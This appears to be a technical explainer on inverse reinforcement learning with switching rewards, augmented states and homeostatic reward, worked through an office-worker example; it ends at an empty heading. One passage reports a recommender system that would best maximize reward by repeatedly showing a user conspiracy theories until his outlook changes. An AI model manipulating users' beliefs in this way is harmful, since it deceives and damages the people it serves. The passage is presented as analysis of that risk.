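# Switching rewards, richer states and memory: how to tell why an agent's goals seem to change

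## What does it mean for a reward to change?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The observer assumes that the agent acted roughly well according to some reward function, a numerical score for what happens at each step, and looks for the function that makes the recorded behaviour least surprising. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. The standard methods in both fields look for one reward function that holds throughout the record, but people and animals often behave as though their reward function had changed partway through.

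Every working day, an office worker comes to the same corridor junction twice in the morning. The first time she turns left, towards the coffee machine, and the second time she turns right, towards her desk, always without hesitating. An observer who records only her position sees her make opposite choices in what looks like the same situation. Her goal may have changed between the two visits, but there are several other possible explanations, and some of them turn out to be the same explanation in different words.

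### Rewards, policies and noisy choice

Both fields describe the agent with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the state that comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the state is the worker's position, the states are patches of floor and the actions are steps in one direction or another. "Markov" means that where she may get to next depends on where she is and what she does now; how she got there makes no difference. Her aim is to make this sum as large as possible on average:

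r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The powers of γ make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, coffee three steps away is worth 0.9³, or about 73%, of coffee now.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities stay the same from one time step to the next. To compare actions one needs their long-run value, Q:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

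The sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over next actions. In words, the value of a step is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of doing as well as possible from wherever the step leads. An agent that never erred would always take the action with the highest Q. Nobody's behaviour is that clean, so IRL usually assumes a Boltzmann policy, also known as softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

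The agent is more likely to choose higher-value actions, and the noise scale σ determines how much more likely. Two actions of equal value are equally likely. If left and right are the only options and left is better by 3σ, the agent turns left about 95% of the time.

Given this formula, IRL becomes a fitting problem. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, define it as finding the reward r that maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions, Σ log π(a | s), where π is the Boltzmann policy that r implies. They note that infinitely many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, so every method needs a further rule for choosing one. IRL is still useful despite this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps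 project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Economists and machine-learning researchers tend to explain the noise in the Boltzmann policy differently. Economists suppose that the agent always picks her best action, but that her reward includes a small random shock for each option, which she can see and the observer cannot. Machine-learning researchers more often suppose that the agent likes to keep her choices somewhat random and gets a bonus for doing so. Although these explanations are psychologically different, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that they yield the same policy when their scales match, so no log of states and actions, at the junction or elsewhere, could tell them apart. Both use a "soft" Q, which replaces the maximum with a smooth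 approximation but is still a function of state and action alone.

### Why one reward on position fails

For any reward that depends only on position, Q depends on the state and the action, not on the time of day or the number of earlier visits. The difference in value between turning left and turning right at the junction is therefore the same on the worker's second visit as on her first. If she valued the coffee machine enough to go there first, she would head for it again when she came back to the junction. Raising the reward at the desk enough to prevent this would make her turn right both times.

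If she were indifferent, left and right would have equal Q, each turn would be a fair coin toss, and on some mornings she would go left and then right by luck. If p is the probability of a left turn at the junction, the probability of left followed by right is p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. Under any reward on position, the probability of seeing this on twenty mornings in a row is therefore at most (1/4)²⁰, about one in a trillion. If the observer had also noted whether she was carrying a cup, and she makes the appropriate turn 95% of the time, the same twenty mornings would have a probability of about 13%. The reward on position that best fits her turns at the junction thus implies that she doesn't care which way she goes, which is badly wrong because she has a strong preference that depends on whether she is carrying a cup.

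The argument assumes that her policy is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change over time. If every position has a reward of zero, every way of walking about the building is optimal, including strictly alternating between left and right. But that reward doesn't predict any particular behavior, so something else would have to explain the alternation. A fixed end to the working day would also let her behave differently at different hours, because the best choice can depend on how much time is left. In that case, the state should include the time, and the reward and policy no longer depend on position alone.

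Rawat and Rust discuss a closely related problem. Ties aside, the optimal policy in an MDP is deterministic, so the bare model cannot account for two people, or one person on two occasions, choosing differently in the same observed state. Economists address this by adding private shocks to the state. A choice that looks random to the observer is then deterministic given the full state, which the observer sees only in part. The idea is good, but the usual version doesn't help with the office worker, because it assumes that the shocks are drawn afresh at each step, with odds that depend only on the current observed state. Although such shocks can make her choice at the junction vary, they can't explain why she turns left before coffee and right after it, day after day. For that, the missing variable has to persist, and something she did earlier has to set it.

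The recorded state is the set of variables in the observer's data at each step, in this case position. An augmented state is the recorded state with one or more variables added.

### Four things that might have happened

Her reward may have switched. On this account, she has a coffee reward and a desk reward, and a hidden mode determines which applies at each step. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) build their method in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* on an MDP of this type, with one reward function for each intention. Zhu and colleagues cite fatigue, satiation and curiosity as reasons an animal's goals might change over time.

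Alternatively, she may have had one reward all along, which depends on whether she is holding a cup, a detail the observer left out. A reward for reaching the machine empty-handed and for reaching the desk with coffee can stay the same all morning. In the augmented state, which includes both her position and the cup, her two turns are choices in different states, so they don't conflict.

The reward may also depend on the order of events. She might get credit for visiting the machine and then the desk, whatever she has in her hands. The office gridworld in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a standard test problem in reinforcement learning, has this form. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through a version on a 12 by 9 grid, where the agent earns 1 for going to the coffee machine and then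 to the office, and 0 otherwise. In the paper's sample run, the agent starts at square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps back, and then goes down twice to the office. It leaves (4, 6) to the left the first time and downward the second, although the task stays the same.

Finally, the reward may have stayed fixed while her beliefs, her skill or her attention changed. She may want the morning paper, expect to find it by the coffee machine, and try her desk when she sees it isn't there. Or she may be new to the building and have taken a wrong turn, or have been distracted by a message. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a weak chess player whose moves look like an attempt to lose if one assumes the player is competent. Inexperience could plausibly explain one odd morning at the junction but probably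 not twenty, since people learn their way around.

### Markovian relative to what?

A common way to sort these accounts is by whether the reward is Markovian. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a reward that depends only on the state, or only on the state, the action and the next state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) calls a reward non-Markovian when it depends on more than the current state, and points out that most IRL methods can find only Markovian rewards. The coffee task is non-Markovian in this sense. Arriving at the office gives a reward of 1 if the agent has been to the machine and 0 if it hasn't, and no function of position alone can return both values for the office.

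But the modeller decides what "the current state" includes. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that the rewards in their office example may be non-Markovian relative to the positions, yet Markovian relative to pairs of a position and a node of the reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through the task. So "non-Markovian" describes a relation between a reward and a choice of state, rather than a property of the reward alone, and one can often make the reward Markovian by adding a variable to the state.

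The known limits on what Markovian rewards can express also depend on the choice of state. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of three ways of specifying a task, there are tasks in some environments that no Markovian reward captures. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, a designer wants every policy that takes action 1 in at least one state to count as equally good. Any Markovian reward that makes all three of those policies optimal also makes the fourth policy, taking action 2 in both states, optimal. This is because the reward for an action in one state cannot depend on the action chosen in the other. (A suitable reward does exist if the three good policies can differ in value, so long as each beats the bad one.) *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies that these limits hold for rewards that are Markovian with respect to the same state space over which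 the designer stated the task. A reward defined on a richer state can depend on more information.

So some of the accounts of the office worker describe the same thing in different words. Within a few lines, Toro Icarte and colleagues say both that different reward functions apply to the agent at different times and that their machine specifies a single reward function over a larger state space. Both descriptions are correct. If a mode changes exactly when she picks up the cup, then "her reward switched from coffee to desk" and "her one reward depends on the cup" describe the same rewards at the same moments.

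Carroll and colleagues have a quite general result of this sort. They let a person's reward vary with her cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates things, and they assume that someone has chosen a way to score whole histories. If the state is the entire history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step and then equals the score, the result is an ordinary MDP with one unchanging reward and the same optimal policies. This construction always works, but that is not very impressive, because a state that contains everything that has happened can accommodate any behaviour. The construction also doesn't help with choosing the score, which requires weighing the evaluations she makes in different cognitive states against each other.

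Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge how much a claim that someone's reward has changed can depend on the method used to learn it. Their working definition of a person's reward function is whatever the best available learning technique would output if applied to her in her present cognitive state. If the technique can't tell hunger or a false belief from a preference, a meal or a piece of news will show up as a change of reward. They find it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, and debatable whether someone's reward has changed when she doesn't want breakfast because she has just eaten it. Those doubts seem well placed. An observer who says the office worker's reward has changed may have found out something about the worker, or may only have used a record that left out how many cups the worker had drunk.

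But the accounts predict different behaviour if someone interferes with her morning. Suppose a colleague hands her a full cup of coffee at the front door. If her reward depends on having the cup, she should turn right the first time she reaches the junction. If it depends on having been to the machine, she should still turn left. If she has a mode that changes at ten o'clock regardless of coffee, she should also turn left at half past nine, but she should turn right at ten even if she has never reached the machine. If she was only ever looking for the newspaper, the cup should make no difference, but telling her where the paper is would make her change direction.

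## How do switching-reward models explain a change of goal?

If the office worker really has two reward functions, one for getting coffee and one for getting to her desk, an observer has to estimate both from data and needs a rule for how she switches between them. Several research groups have built such models, mostly to describe mice in mazes. The models treat the rewards similarly and differ mainly in the switching rule.

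### The hidden-mode MDP

The first methods with several rewards assigned only one to each trajectory, which is a single unbroken recording of states and actions. They could separate coffee drinkers from people who go straight to work, but they couldn't describe one person who does both in a morning. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, allowed several rewards within a trajectory. They took up a question from the early IRL papers about whether an observer can find rewards that each explain part of someone's behaviour when no single reward explains all of it. Their example is a driver who starts out on the highway to get lunch and may change route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

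*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying structure a hidden-mode MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a finite set of modes, a reward r_z for each mode z, and probabilities P(z′ | z) for moving between modes. At each step the agent chooses an action from the policy for its current reward, and then both the state and the mode may change. The mode affects the worker's goal but not what the worker's actions do, so a left turn in the building leads to the same place in either mode. The mode is hidden only from the observer, since the agent acts on it directly.

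If the observer knew the modes, the probability of the recorded actions together with those modes would be a simple product:

P(z₀) π(a₀ | s₀, z₀) × P(z₁ | z₀) π(a₁ | s₁, z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) π(a₂ | s₂, z₂) × …

Here π(a | s, z) is the Boltzmann policy for reward r_z. The observer doesn't know the modes, the rewards or the switching probabilities. With two modes, a record of 500 steps has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible mode sequences, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

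### Fitting by expectation-maximization

The observer needs the rewards to work out which mode the worker was probably in at each step, but needs the modes to fit each reward to its own part of the record. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between these two tasks. The E-step computes the probability of each mode at each step under the current guess. The M-step refits everything else, using those probabilities as weights.

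Zhu and colleagues prove that the M-step splits into separate problems. The logarithm of the product above is a sum, and each term involves only the starting probabilities, only the switching probabilities or only one mode's reward. Each reward therefore has its own IRL problem, which weights each step by the probability that the agent was in that mode at the time.

This example works through one update by hand. Suppose an observer records the worker's turns on five visits to the junction as left, left, straight on, right and right. Let γ = 0, which leaves planning aside for now and makes Q equal to the reward, and let the noise scale be 1. The starting guess has two modes. The coffee mode gives left, straight on and right probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the desk mode gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The modes are equally likely at the first visit, and each has a 20% chance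 of changing into the other between visits.

For the E-step, a forward pass computes the probability of the actions so far together with each mode. At the first visit this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for coffee and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for desk. At the second visit she may have stayed in the same mode or switched into it:

- coffee: (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.110
- desk: (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.026

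A backward pass works from the last visit to the first and gives the probability of the remaining actions from each mode. After the second visit, the remaining actions are straight on, right and right, which have a probability of 0.0317 from coffee mode and 0.0499 from desk mode. Multiplying these by the forward-pass probabilities gives 0.00349 for coffee and 0.00130 for desk, so the probability that she was in coffee mode at the second visit is 0.00349/(0.00349 + 0.00130), or 73%. Across the five visits, the probabilities of coffee mode are 77%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 23%. A left turn alone would have made coffee mode 71% likely. The probability at the first visit is higher because another left turn follows.

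In the M-step, the observer adds up the coffee-mode weights for each action. The left turns total 0.77 + 0.73 = 1.50, going straight on has 0.50, and the right turns total 0.27 + 0.23 = 0.50. Dividing each by the overall total of 2.50 gives the new coffee policy. Under the Boltzmann formula, the difference in Q between two actions equals the difference in their log-probabilities, so the policy determines the rewards up to a constant. The constant used in the table makes the rewards average zero.

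| Coffee mode | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Policy after | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reward before | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| Reward after | 0.73 | −0.37 | −0.36 |

The changes to the desk mode mirror those to the coffee mode. The same weights update the switching rule, raising the chance of moving from coffee to desk from 20% to 32% and lowering the chance of moving back to 11%. The fit has started to reflect that coffee comes first, though nobody supplied that fact. The probability of the whole record has about doubled, from 0.0048 to 0.0098. The observer would now run the E-step again with the new numbers and continue until they settle.

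When γ is above zero, the worker may turn left because of what lies further along the corridor, so the reward for the turn itself should also exclude the value of what comes after. Zhu and colleagues subtract the discounted value of the best next action from each log-probability before they solve for the reward. The solution has a closed form, which they get by solving a small set of linear equations for each state. When the transition probabilities are unknown, they use a version that learns from samples.

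EM improves the fit from any starting point, but it can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Nguyen and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points. Zhu and colleagues used 10, and started with modes that persist about 95% of the time. They kept the run with the highest score on the test data, so that score somewhat overstates how well the model would do on new data. They also used the weights as probabilities when assigning steps to each mode's dataset, so a step with a 77% chance of belonging to coffee mode had a 77% chance of going into that mode's dataset.

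Matching behaviour in this way doesn't require rewards. Ke and colleagues show that when each action leads to a different, certain next state, their model without memory has the same form as a hidden Markov model of movement, a standard tool in neuroscience that switches between patterns of behaviour without inferring goals. And when the reward may take any value for each state and action, as in the table above, every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a reward that reproduces it. So the change in policy is the evidence that something switched. That the reward switched is a further assumption, which would matter if the building changed and the worker had to plan a new route.

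### What makes the mode change?

The oldest of the mouse models has no discrete modes. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, blend several "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every location. The reward at time t is

r_t(s) = α₁,t u₁(s) + α₂,t u₂(s) + …

where the u's are the maps and the α's are weights that drift. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random step, because thirst and fatigue should change slowly compared with single decisions. This also keeps the number of unknowns down. On a grid of 25 squares over 50 time steps, a separate reward for every square and moment would need 1,250 numbers, while two maps with drifting weights need 150. The fitting alternates between improving the maps with the weights held fixed and improving the weights with the maps held fixed.

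A worker halfway through such a drift wants both coffee and her desk, each at half strength, which is different from wanting only one of them while the observer is unsure which. Zhu and colleagues think animals switch abruptly, and in a simulation they found that allowing larger random steps did little to help the drifting model reproduce abrupt switches.

Dynamic IRL also ties its weights to the time step. All trajectories share the same weights at step 10, so the model assumes that the worker's interest in coffee fades at the same moment every morning, even if she arrives to find a queue. Ashwood and colleagues dealt with this by first grouping mouse trajectories that followed a similar course, and they report that the method needs more than a hundred trajectories. Dynamic IRL also keeps a table with a reward for each state, which works for a maze with 127 nodes. *Learning Reusable Behavioral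 Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) objects that an algorithm based on such tables doesn't fit animals moving freely through continuous space.

Multi-intention inverse Q-learning, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a memoryless chain, in which the next mode depends only on the present one. Switches can happen at different times on different mornings, but they are as likely in the corridor as at the coffee machine. No single switching probability makes her both reach the machine reliably and leave it promptly. Suppose there are three steps on her way to the machine at which she could switch. If the probability is 10% at each step, she gets there on only 73% of mornings and otherwise turns back without coffee. If it is 1%, she gets there on 97% of mornings, but then stands at the machine for 100 steps on average before wanting to go to her desk.

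Nguyen and colleagues solve this by letting the switching probabilities depend on the state. The chance of changing from coffee to desk can be near zero in the corridor and near one at the machine. The observer can estimate a separate set of probabilities for each visited state, or fit a logistic function of features that might influence the change. The logistic function has fewer unknowns and also predicts the probabilities for places the agent never visited. In one of their simulated worlds, such a function gives an agent heading for its destination a 27% chance of giving up at a square with a barrier, and a chance of about six in a million at a square without one.

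They tried this on 59 taxi journeys in Singapore between the same two points, over a network of 193 road segments, with the taxi's speed as the feature. One of the two fitted rewards favoured driving straight to the destination and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers on the direct route rarely changed their minds, whatever their speed. Drivers on the detour tended to stick with it in slow traffic and to switch to the direct route once they were moving fast. When the observers allowed a third reward, two of the three came out similar. (Zhu and colleagues describe this method as restricted to a special class of "linearly solvable" environments. That seems to be a mistake, since Nguyen and colleagues list those environments as future work.)

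SWIRL, the method of Ke and colleagues, keeps the state-dependent switching and also lets each mode's reward depend on the last L states. With L = 2, a water reward can apply to arriving at the water port but not to staying there. With L = 1, SWIRL reduces to the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and if the switching also ignores the state, it reduces to the memoryless chain. An observer can therefore add state-dependent switching and history-dependent rewards one at a time and see which improves the fit.

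They make switches depend on location because, they suggest, a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably look for something else to do, while a mouse far from the port has probably been away long enough to get thirsty again. Location is then a stand-in for thirst, but a mouse that drank and hurried to the far end of the maze would be far from the port without being thirsty.

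Sheng and colleagues' model, PRISM, uses the agent's history to set a weight for each mode. A small recurrent neural network, with about 50,000 parameters, takes in the record one step at a time, updates an internal summary of what has happened so far, and produces the weights from that summary. To test the model, they simulated an agent whose chance of switching goals is 15% after one barrier, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. A rule that depends only on the present mode and location would give the same chance at a given barrier every time, but the network can in effect learn to count the barriers. For the mouse data only, Sheng and colleagues also penalized rapid changes in the weights.

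In the E-step, PRISM multiplies the network's weight for each mode by the probability of the observed action under that mode, then rescales the products so they sum to 1. The inferred mode at one step doesn't depend directly on the inferred mode at the step before, so PRISM needs no forward and backward passes. With n steps and K modes, this takes on the order of nK operations, while a chain takes on the order of nK² because each step involves every pair of previous and current modes.

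| Method | What governs the change | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL (Ashwood and colleagues) | Random drift of the weights on goal maps | One Bellman solution per time step; 20 minutes on a laptop for about 4,000 decisions |
| Multi-intention inverse Q-learning (Zhu and colleagues) | Present mode | nK² for the modes |
| Locally consistent IRL (Nguyen and colleagues) | Present mode and current state | nK² for the modes; nK² times the number of states for the switching rule |
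| SWIRL (Ke and colleagues) | Present mode and current state, with rewards on the last L states | States grow to the power L: 127 become 16,129 at L = 2 |
| PRISM (Sheng and colleagues) | Network's summary of the history | nK for the modes; about 5 minutes in all for the mouse maze |

With three modes, the reduction from nK² to nK is a factor of three. It matters little in the mouse maze, where PRISM took only 0.03 of the 1.92 seconds in each round of EM to infer modes. Most of the remaining time went on the rewards. On a much larger set of robot recordings, mode inference took nearly half the time, so the reduction could be useful there.

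A more serious problem is that, in the experiments on tabular states, the network's input at each step includes the action at that same step. This is fine for labelling a finished recording, but it means that the weights are not a forecast. The network could put all its weight on coffee mode whenever the input is a left turn, and on desk mode whenever it is a right turn. Left and right would then each get a probability of, say, 0.95 at the same junction, but the probabilities in a real prediction can't add up to more than 1. If the published held-out scores use these weights unchanged, they are not directly comparable with the scores of a chain, which has to assign its probabilities before the action.

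### Does the agent expect its goal to change?

All these models include the possibility that the worker's goal will change. Whether she takes that possibility into account herself depends on the formula for Q, known as the Bellman equation. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both use, for each mode z,

Q_z(s, a) = r_z(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q_z(s′, a′)

The equation has the same z on both sides and doesn't include the probability of leaving the mode. The agent is therefore non-anticipating, which means that in coffee mode she plans as if she will want coffee forever. If her chance of leaving the mode is 5% at each step, she has only a 36% chance of still being in it twenty steps later, but she values coffee twenty steps away as though she were certain to want it when she arrives.

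Nguyen and colleagues replace the maximum with a smoother average, but their equation also contains only one mode's reward. In dynamic IRL, the value at time t depends on the reward at time t and on next-step values also labeled t, so the agent plans as if its current weights will last. Ke and colleagues don't write out a Bellman equation in their methods section, but they state that the current mode's reward determines the optimal policy, and they compute each policy from its own reward. This suggests that their agent is also non-anticipating.

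For an anticipating agent, the equation would have to average over the modes she might be in next:

Q_z(s, a) = r_z(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ P(z′ | z, s′) max Q_z′(s′, a′)

This agent values a future cup of coffee by how much she will want it at the time, so she might skip the coffee queue if she expects to lose interest before reaching the front. Modelling someone who knows that her goals will change but judges the future by her present ones would require a different equation.

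Only Nguyen and colleagues argue for leaving out the agent's planning for future switches. They point out that the features that trigger a switch are often things the agent finds out on the spot, such as the traffic on a particular road. Without knowing those features or how likely they are, the agent can't calculate its chances of switching, so it can't plan for a switch. They conclude that their model doesn't reduce to ordinary IRL with a single reward. The argument is convincing for a driver surprised by a toll, but much less so for a commuter who meets the same toll every day, or for the office worker, who surely knows at nine o'clock that she will soon want to sit down and work.

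Another reason for the assumption is that it makes the computation much easier. Each mode's Q involves only its own reward, so the M-step splits into separate IRL problems. In the anticipating equation, the value of turning left in coffee mode also depends on the desk reward and the switching probabilities, so the observer would have to fit all of them together. Easier computation isn't evidence that people or mice plan as the assumption says.

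### The case for hidden modes

The best argument for these models is that the observer doesn't need to know in advance what matters. To explain the worker's two turns with a single reward, the observer has to think of the cup and record it. For a mouse alone in the dark for seven hours, or a person whose day is full of small events, there may be hundreds of things that could matter. A switching model needs only a number of modes and a record of behaviour to estimate when the goal changed. The observer can then look at those moments for a cause. In one taxi journey, Nguyen and colleagues found that the fitted switch came as the driver turned off an uphill slip road onto flat ground, where he could drive faster.

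Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people remotely operating robot arms. They gave PRISM no labels for what the operators were doing and did not specify that closing the gripper was an important event. With four modes, PRISM divided the recordings into stretches that they could recognise as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments.

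Hidden modes can also represent changes that no recorded variable explains. The worker may remember a deadline halfway down the corridor, or just stop wanting coffee. If the cause leaves no trace in the data, a richer state built from those data can't include it, but a hidden mode can still change with some probability. A model that doesn't allow this would have to treat the change as noise in her choices, even if she then behaved consistently for the next half hour.

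This freedom makes it easy to find modes. In the robot recordings, the held-out log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two modes to −0.82 with six and had not levelled off. Sheng and colleagues reported four modes because the additional ones picked out brief gripper movements, which the researchers could no longer interpret as separate goals. Zhu and colleagues regard choosing the number by hand as an advantage, since researchers can decide how finely to divide behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is a useful description, but it means that a fit with three modes is weak evidence that the animal has three goals.

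## When does one fixed reward over a richer state explain it?

A mode in a fitted switching model may represent a change in the worker's goal, or a change in something else, such as a cup, her thirst or a deadline, while her goal stayed the same. In principle, one can always describe the modes the second way by including the mode in the state and using a single fixed reward. Whether that reward produces the same behaviour depends on how the worker plans.

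### Moving the mode into the state

Let the augmented state be x = (s, z), the worker's position together with her mode, and define one reward on it:

R(x, a) = r_z(s, a)

Switching from coffee mode to desk mode changes x, just as walking down the corridor does, but R stays the same. The transition probabilities of the new MDP are P(s′ | s, a) × P(z′ | z, s′). Putting these into the ordinary Bellman equation for x gives the equation for an anticipating agent, who averages over the modes she might be in next. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, a Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so the two descriptions give the same Q and the same policy. The same argument works for the soft Q.

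It fails for a non-anticipating agent, and one example is enough to prove it. Suppose the building has two coffee machines. The near one is 4 steps away, with the worker's desk another 10 steps beyond it. The far one is 6 steps away and 1 step from her desk. Coffee is worth 10 in coffee mode, sitting down is worth 10 in desk mode, γ is 0.9, and she changes to desk mode as soon as she has a cup. If she plans over x, she compares

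- near machine: 10 × 0.9⁴ + 10 × 0.9¹⁴ = 8.8
- far machine: 10 × 0.9⁶ + 10 × 0.9⁷ = 10.1

and goes to the far machine. A non-anticipating worker leaves the desk out of the sum. Her first cup is worth 6.6 at the near machine and 5.3 at the far one, and any further cups she imagines drinking favour the near machine too, so she goes there. Both workers have the same rewards, the same modes and the same switching rule, but they walk off in different directions. In general, then, R reproduces a switching agent only if that agent plans over x. The exceptions are cases where planning for the other mode makes no difference, for instance because γ is zero or because the mode never changes.

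This is the substantive difference between the two accounts. One can still find some fixed reward over x that makes a planner imitate the non-anticipating worker, by adding a correction to R:

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [V_z(s′) − Σ P(z′ | z, s′) V_z′(s′)]

Here V_z(s) is the value that the non-anticipating worker assigns to position s in mode z. The correction depends on the building's layout and the switching probabilities, so if someone moved the desk, this supposedly fixed reward would have to change.

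Foresight alone doesn't satisfy the condition. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that ignore future changes in their utility function, agents that foresee them but judge the future by their present utility, and agents that judge each later step by the utility they will have by then. Only the last kind matches R. A worker of the second kind knows that she will soon want to sit down, but in coffee mode she gives that no weight, so she too picks the near machine.

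An agent that does match R also has a reason to manage its own modes. Carroll and colleagues study the same objective, which they call real-time reward, in a recommender system whose user's outlook can change. In their example, showing a man conspiracy theories earns a reward of −100 the first time, judged by his original outlook, but +100 each later time, once he has become a believer. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is always to show them. Similarly, an office worker who planned over x might take extra steps to get into whichever mode was easier to satisfy, which a non-anticipating model would give her no reason to do.

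Many models include a hidden variable alongside the state without settling this. *IDIL* (2024), an imitation-learning method, tries to match the behaviour of an expert whose actions depend on the task and on a changing intent. The probability of each intent depends on the previous intent and the state of the task. An observer could use such a model to predict the worker's turns without knowing whether she plans for her next intent.

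### Bodily needs

If the added variable is a mode, little has changed except the notation. The account becomes more interesting when the variable is something with a life of its own, such as thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive an animal's reward from the state of its body. They represent the body as a list H of levels, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a set point h*. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

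D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome that changes the levels by K is the resulting fall in drive, D(H) − D(H + K). In the simplest case, with one need and n = m = 1, drive is the distance from the set point. If the set point for water is 10 and a drink adds 3, an animal at level 4 goes from a distance of 6 to a distance of 3, so the reward for drinking is 3. At level 9 the drink takes it past the set point to 12, so the distance grows from 1 to 2 and the same rule gives a reward of −1.

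With n = m = 1, a drink is worth the same to a parched animal as to a slightly thirsty one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use n > m > 1, which makes a drink worth more when the deficit is larger. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive for a single need is the distance squared.

| Water level before the drink | Reward if drive is distance | Reward if drive is distance squared |
|---|---|---|
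| 1 | 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 |

Needs also compete. If an animal is 3 units short of food and 6 short of water, with the same n and m, a meal that removes its hunger gives a reward of only 1.1, while a drink of 3 units gives 24.4. Once the animal has drunk its fill, the meal gives 9 and another drink would give −3.7. An observer who records only where the animal goes would see it switch from seeking water to seeking food, and a switching model with two modes would describe this quite well. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases of such competition, including calcium deprivation, which reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

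They also prove that, with γ below 1, the policy that collects the most reward is the policy that keeps the body closest to its set points. In discrete time the reason is that most of the terms combine:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so getting more reward means having less discounted drive later. If γ were 1, only the first and last drive levels would matter, and a dangerous detour wouldn't reduce total reward as long as the animal recovered by the end.

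Because the reward depends on the body's state, a planner will act before it has any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin apply this to an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature faded. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so their bodies had been warming up in advance. A simulated agent learns the same response when it is rewarded for drive reduction over the 24 hours after each choice. Keramati and Gutkin point out that a theory that multiplies a stored reward by the present need gives the animal no reason to warm up, because it isn't cold when the cue comes. The same objection applies to an agent that doesn't anticipate and enters a keep-warm mode only when it gets cold. The experiment is evidence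 that animals can prepare for a later bodily state, but a temperature reflex is quite different from choosing a route through a maze, and the simulation shows only that planning is enough to produce the reflex.

### Deadlines, timers and things carried

Other variables belong to the environment. One is the cup, which changes what the worker can gain by turning left. Another is the time left before a meeting, which can change her behaviour even if nothing about her or the building has changed.

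With a deadline, the value of a position also depends on h, the number of steps left:

V(s, h) = max [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, h − 1)], with V(s, 0) = 0

One solves this backwards, starting with one step left. Suppose the coffee machine is 3 steps to the left of the junction and the desk is 4 steps to the right. A first cup is worth 5, reaching the desk before the meeting is worth 10, and her walk ends when she sits down. Getting coffee and then going to the desk takes 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps. If she is at the junction without a cup and has 10 or more steps left, she should turn left and collect 15. With between 4 and 9 steps left she can't do both, so she should turn right. With exactly 3 left she can reach only the coffee, so she should turn left again. Her goal appears to change twice, although the reward stays the same. If the state is (position, cup, steps left), her policy is stationary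 and the fixed reward fully explains her behaviour.

Timers work in the same way. A machine that takes five minutes to warm up is worth visiting at some times and not at others, so the state needs to include the time since someone switched it on. For a mouse, the time since its last drink would be a more direct stand-in for thirst than its distance from the water port. Time is also easy to record, so it is a sensible variable to try early.

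### Remembering the last few positions

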